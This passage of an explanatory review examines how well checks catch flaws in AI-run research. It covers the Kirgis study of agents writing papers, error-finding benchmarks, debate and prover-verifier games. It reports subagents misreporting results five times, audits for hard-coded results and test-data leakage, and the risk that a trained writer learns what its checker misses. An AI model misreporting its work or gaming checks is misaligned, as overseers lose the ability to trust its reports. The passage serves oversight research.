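Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tables was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to work on each question, plus computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work.

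They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but relied on hand-picked or artificial data and drew conclusions that the results couldn't support. In the study on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

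Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented results in either paper. Subagents had misreported results five times, but the main agent corrected them before the final draft. Experts firmly rejected both papers, yet a reviewer who only checked the numbers against the records would have found little wrong.

The agents also received reviews from AI tools, which raised many of the same objections as the experts but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

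Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Epoch AI's study covers only one research task. Neither study shows how often AI-run research fails, but together they show that an agent can mislead readers with real results and can reach a bad conclusion even when it reports its work honestly.

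### How well models find errors in research

If records can't show whether the research is sound, a model may be able to find the flaws by reading it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on long solutions to difficult problems. Some solutions were correct, and others contained errors that experts had identified. The models had to decide whether each solution was flawed and, if so, name the error. The table gives the best model score for each task, and the maximum F1 score is 1.

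| Material | Correct or flawed? (F1) | Names the error | Human experts name the error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science answers | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| Answers that apply mathematical theorems | 0.87 | 87% | not tested |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Code reviews with the right verdict but faulty reasons | not tested | 40% | 26% |

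A model can recognise that something is wrong without finding the actual error. A reviewer needs to know the error, because fixing the wrong part of an analysis leaves its conclusion unsupported. Models had the most trouble with arguments that reached the right verdict for bad reasons. This matters for research because a plausible conclusion can rest on an experiment that doesn't support it. For the medical answers, the human scores are a weak comparison because they come from a single clinician.

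Full papers are harder for models to check. For a test called SPOT, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The best-performing model, OpenAI's o3, found only 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. At that rate, a reviewer would read about 16 reports to find one confirmed error. Some of the other reports may have described real errors that nobody had recorded, though Son and colleagues think this unlikely.

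*FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, with each error invalidating a main claim. GPT-5 located 39.1% of the errors when it could suggest ten passages per paper.

More recent scores are much better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could find 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them when given a single request. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and examines the difficult ones at greater length, found 89.7%.

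The rise from 21.1% to 55.2% exaggerates the progress, because the earlier test included duplicated images, which o3 never detected, and used a stricter grading rule. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors within four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms came with the 89.7%.

They surveyed authors who had tried an earlier version of the tool before submitting papers to two computer science conferences. At STOC, which specialises in theory, 11.6% of 124 respondents said it had found a theoretical gap that took more than an hour to fix. At the machine learning conference ICML, 35.4% of 733 said so. But only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML considered its comments mostly or entirely factual. Authors can quickly dismiss a mistaken comment on their own paper, while an outside reviewer might spend hours on it.

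The errors a reviewer finds should also affect its verdict. In another experiment, Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 real papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one wrong number, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Anyone using AI reviews to decide which papers to trust should read the specific objections and largely ignore the score.

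### What other methods add

Several other methods can examine questions that the records leave open:

| Method | What it adds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Objections to the design and reasoning | Someone who can tell which objections are right |
| Debate | Arguments on both sides of a disputed point | A judge who can follow them |
| Prover–verifier game | A writer trained to give reasons that a weaker model can check | Control over the writer's training |
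| Replication | New evidence on whether the result holds | Data, computing time and often a new experiment |
| Machine-checked proof | Very strong evidence that a proof is valid | A mathematical claim and a correct formal statement |

A model critiquing the report on method A might object that the standard method was not tuned. In a debate, a second model could reply that the method's default settings are already the best known, and a judge would decide who was right. Recchia and colleagues warn that debate may work less well on harder questions, because telling the truth may give a debater less of an advantage when the reasons are difficult to explain.

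A *prover–verifier game* trains a capable model, the prover, to justify its answers in a way that a weaker but trusted model, the verifier, can check. This could produce clearer arguments about method A, but the verifier still couldn't detect that the agent had selected the best run without seeing the missing ones. Training a writer against any checker also risks teaching it what the checker overlooks.

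Replication can test the result itself. Rerunning the same code on the same data would catch an invented number but repeat the mistake with the phone calls. A better test would be to rewrite the program from its description and run it on next year's attendance data. AI agents could do some of this work, although the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that they still fell far short of people at reproducing research results. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have become much better at reproducing published studies over the past two years.

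Machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee but covers the narrowest range of claims. A program confirms that every step follows from the definitions and assumptions, so reviewers don't have to read a long proof. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes linking a claim proved this way to the theorem's formal statement and the proof checker's output.

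People must still read the theorem, its definitions and any added assumptions to confirm that the formal statement means what the report claims. If the theorem is about a computer program, they also need separate evidence that it describes the version people run. A formal proof could not establish that method A predicts absences well, because that depends on how pupils behave.

### Do record checks catch the failures that matter?

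There is good evidence that checking agents' papers against records would catch many of their problems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined a benchmark in which a judge model had passed only 21 of 135 AI-written submissions for integrity. Most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the underlying work. The judge rarely found cheating such as hard-coded results or the use of test data in training. A program can easily detect when a number in a paper isn't linked to a run.

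However, an integrity audit checks for reporting problems, so its results can't show that these are the most common failures in research overall. The exact pass rate is also uncertain, because a second judge model with a different setup passed twice as many submissions as the first on a sample of 30.

The objection from AI safety is that the most dangerous errors may not show up in the records. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets errors through. Chen and colleagues consider their own project safer because its agents tried to reduce known problems, such as deception by AI models, for which public tests exist. Researchers can then judge a fix by its test score, though only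 as well as the test captures the problem.

A report might conclude from 1,000 test conversations that a new AI system doesn't deceive its users. Every number could match the logs, and the code could match the report, but the conclusion would still be unsupported if none of the conversations gave the system a reason to deceive anyone. A company that trusted the report might then release a dangerous system.

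The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues lends some support to this objection, since experts rejected conclusions that came with accurate records. Record checks are still useful, because a reviewer can't judge a test properly if the reported results are wrong. But a reviewer should get separate verdicts on whether the number matches the run and whether the test supports the conclusion. For method A, a program could check the number in seconds, but judging the conclusion may require someone who knows when the school phones parents.
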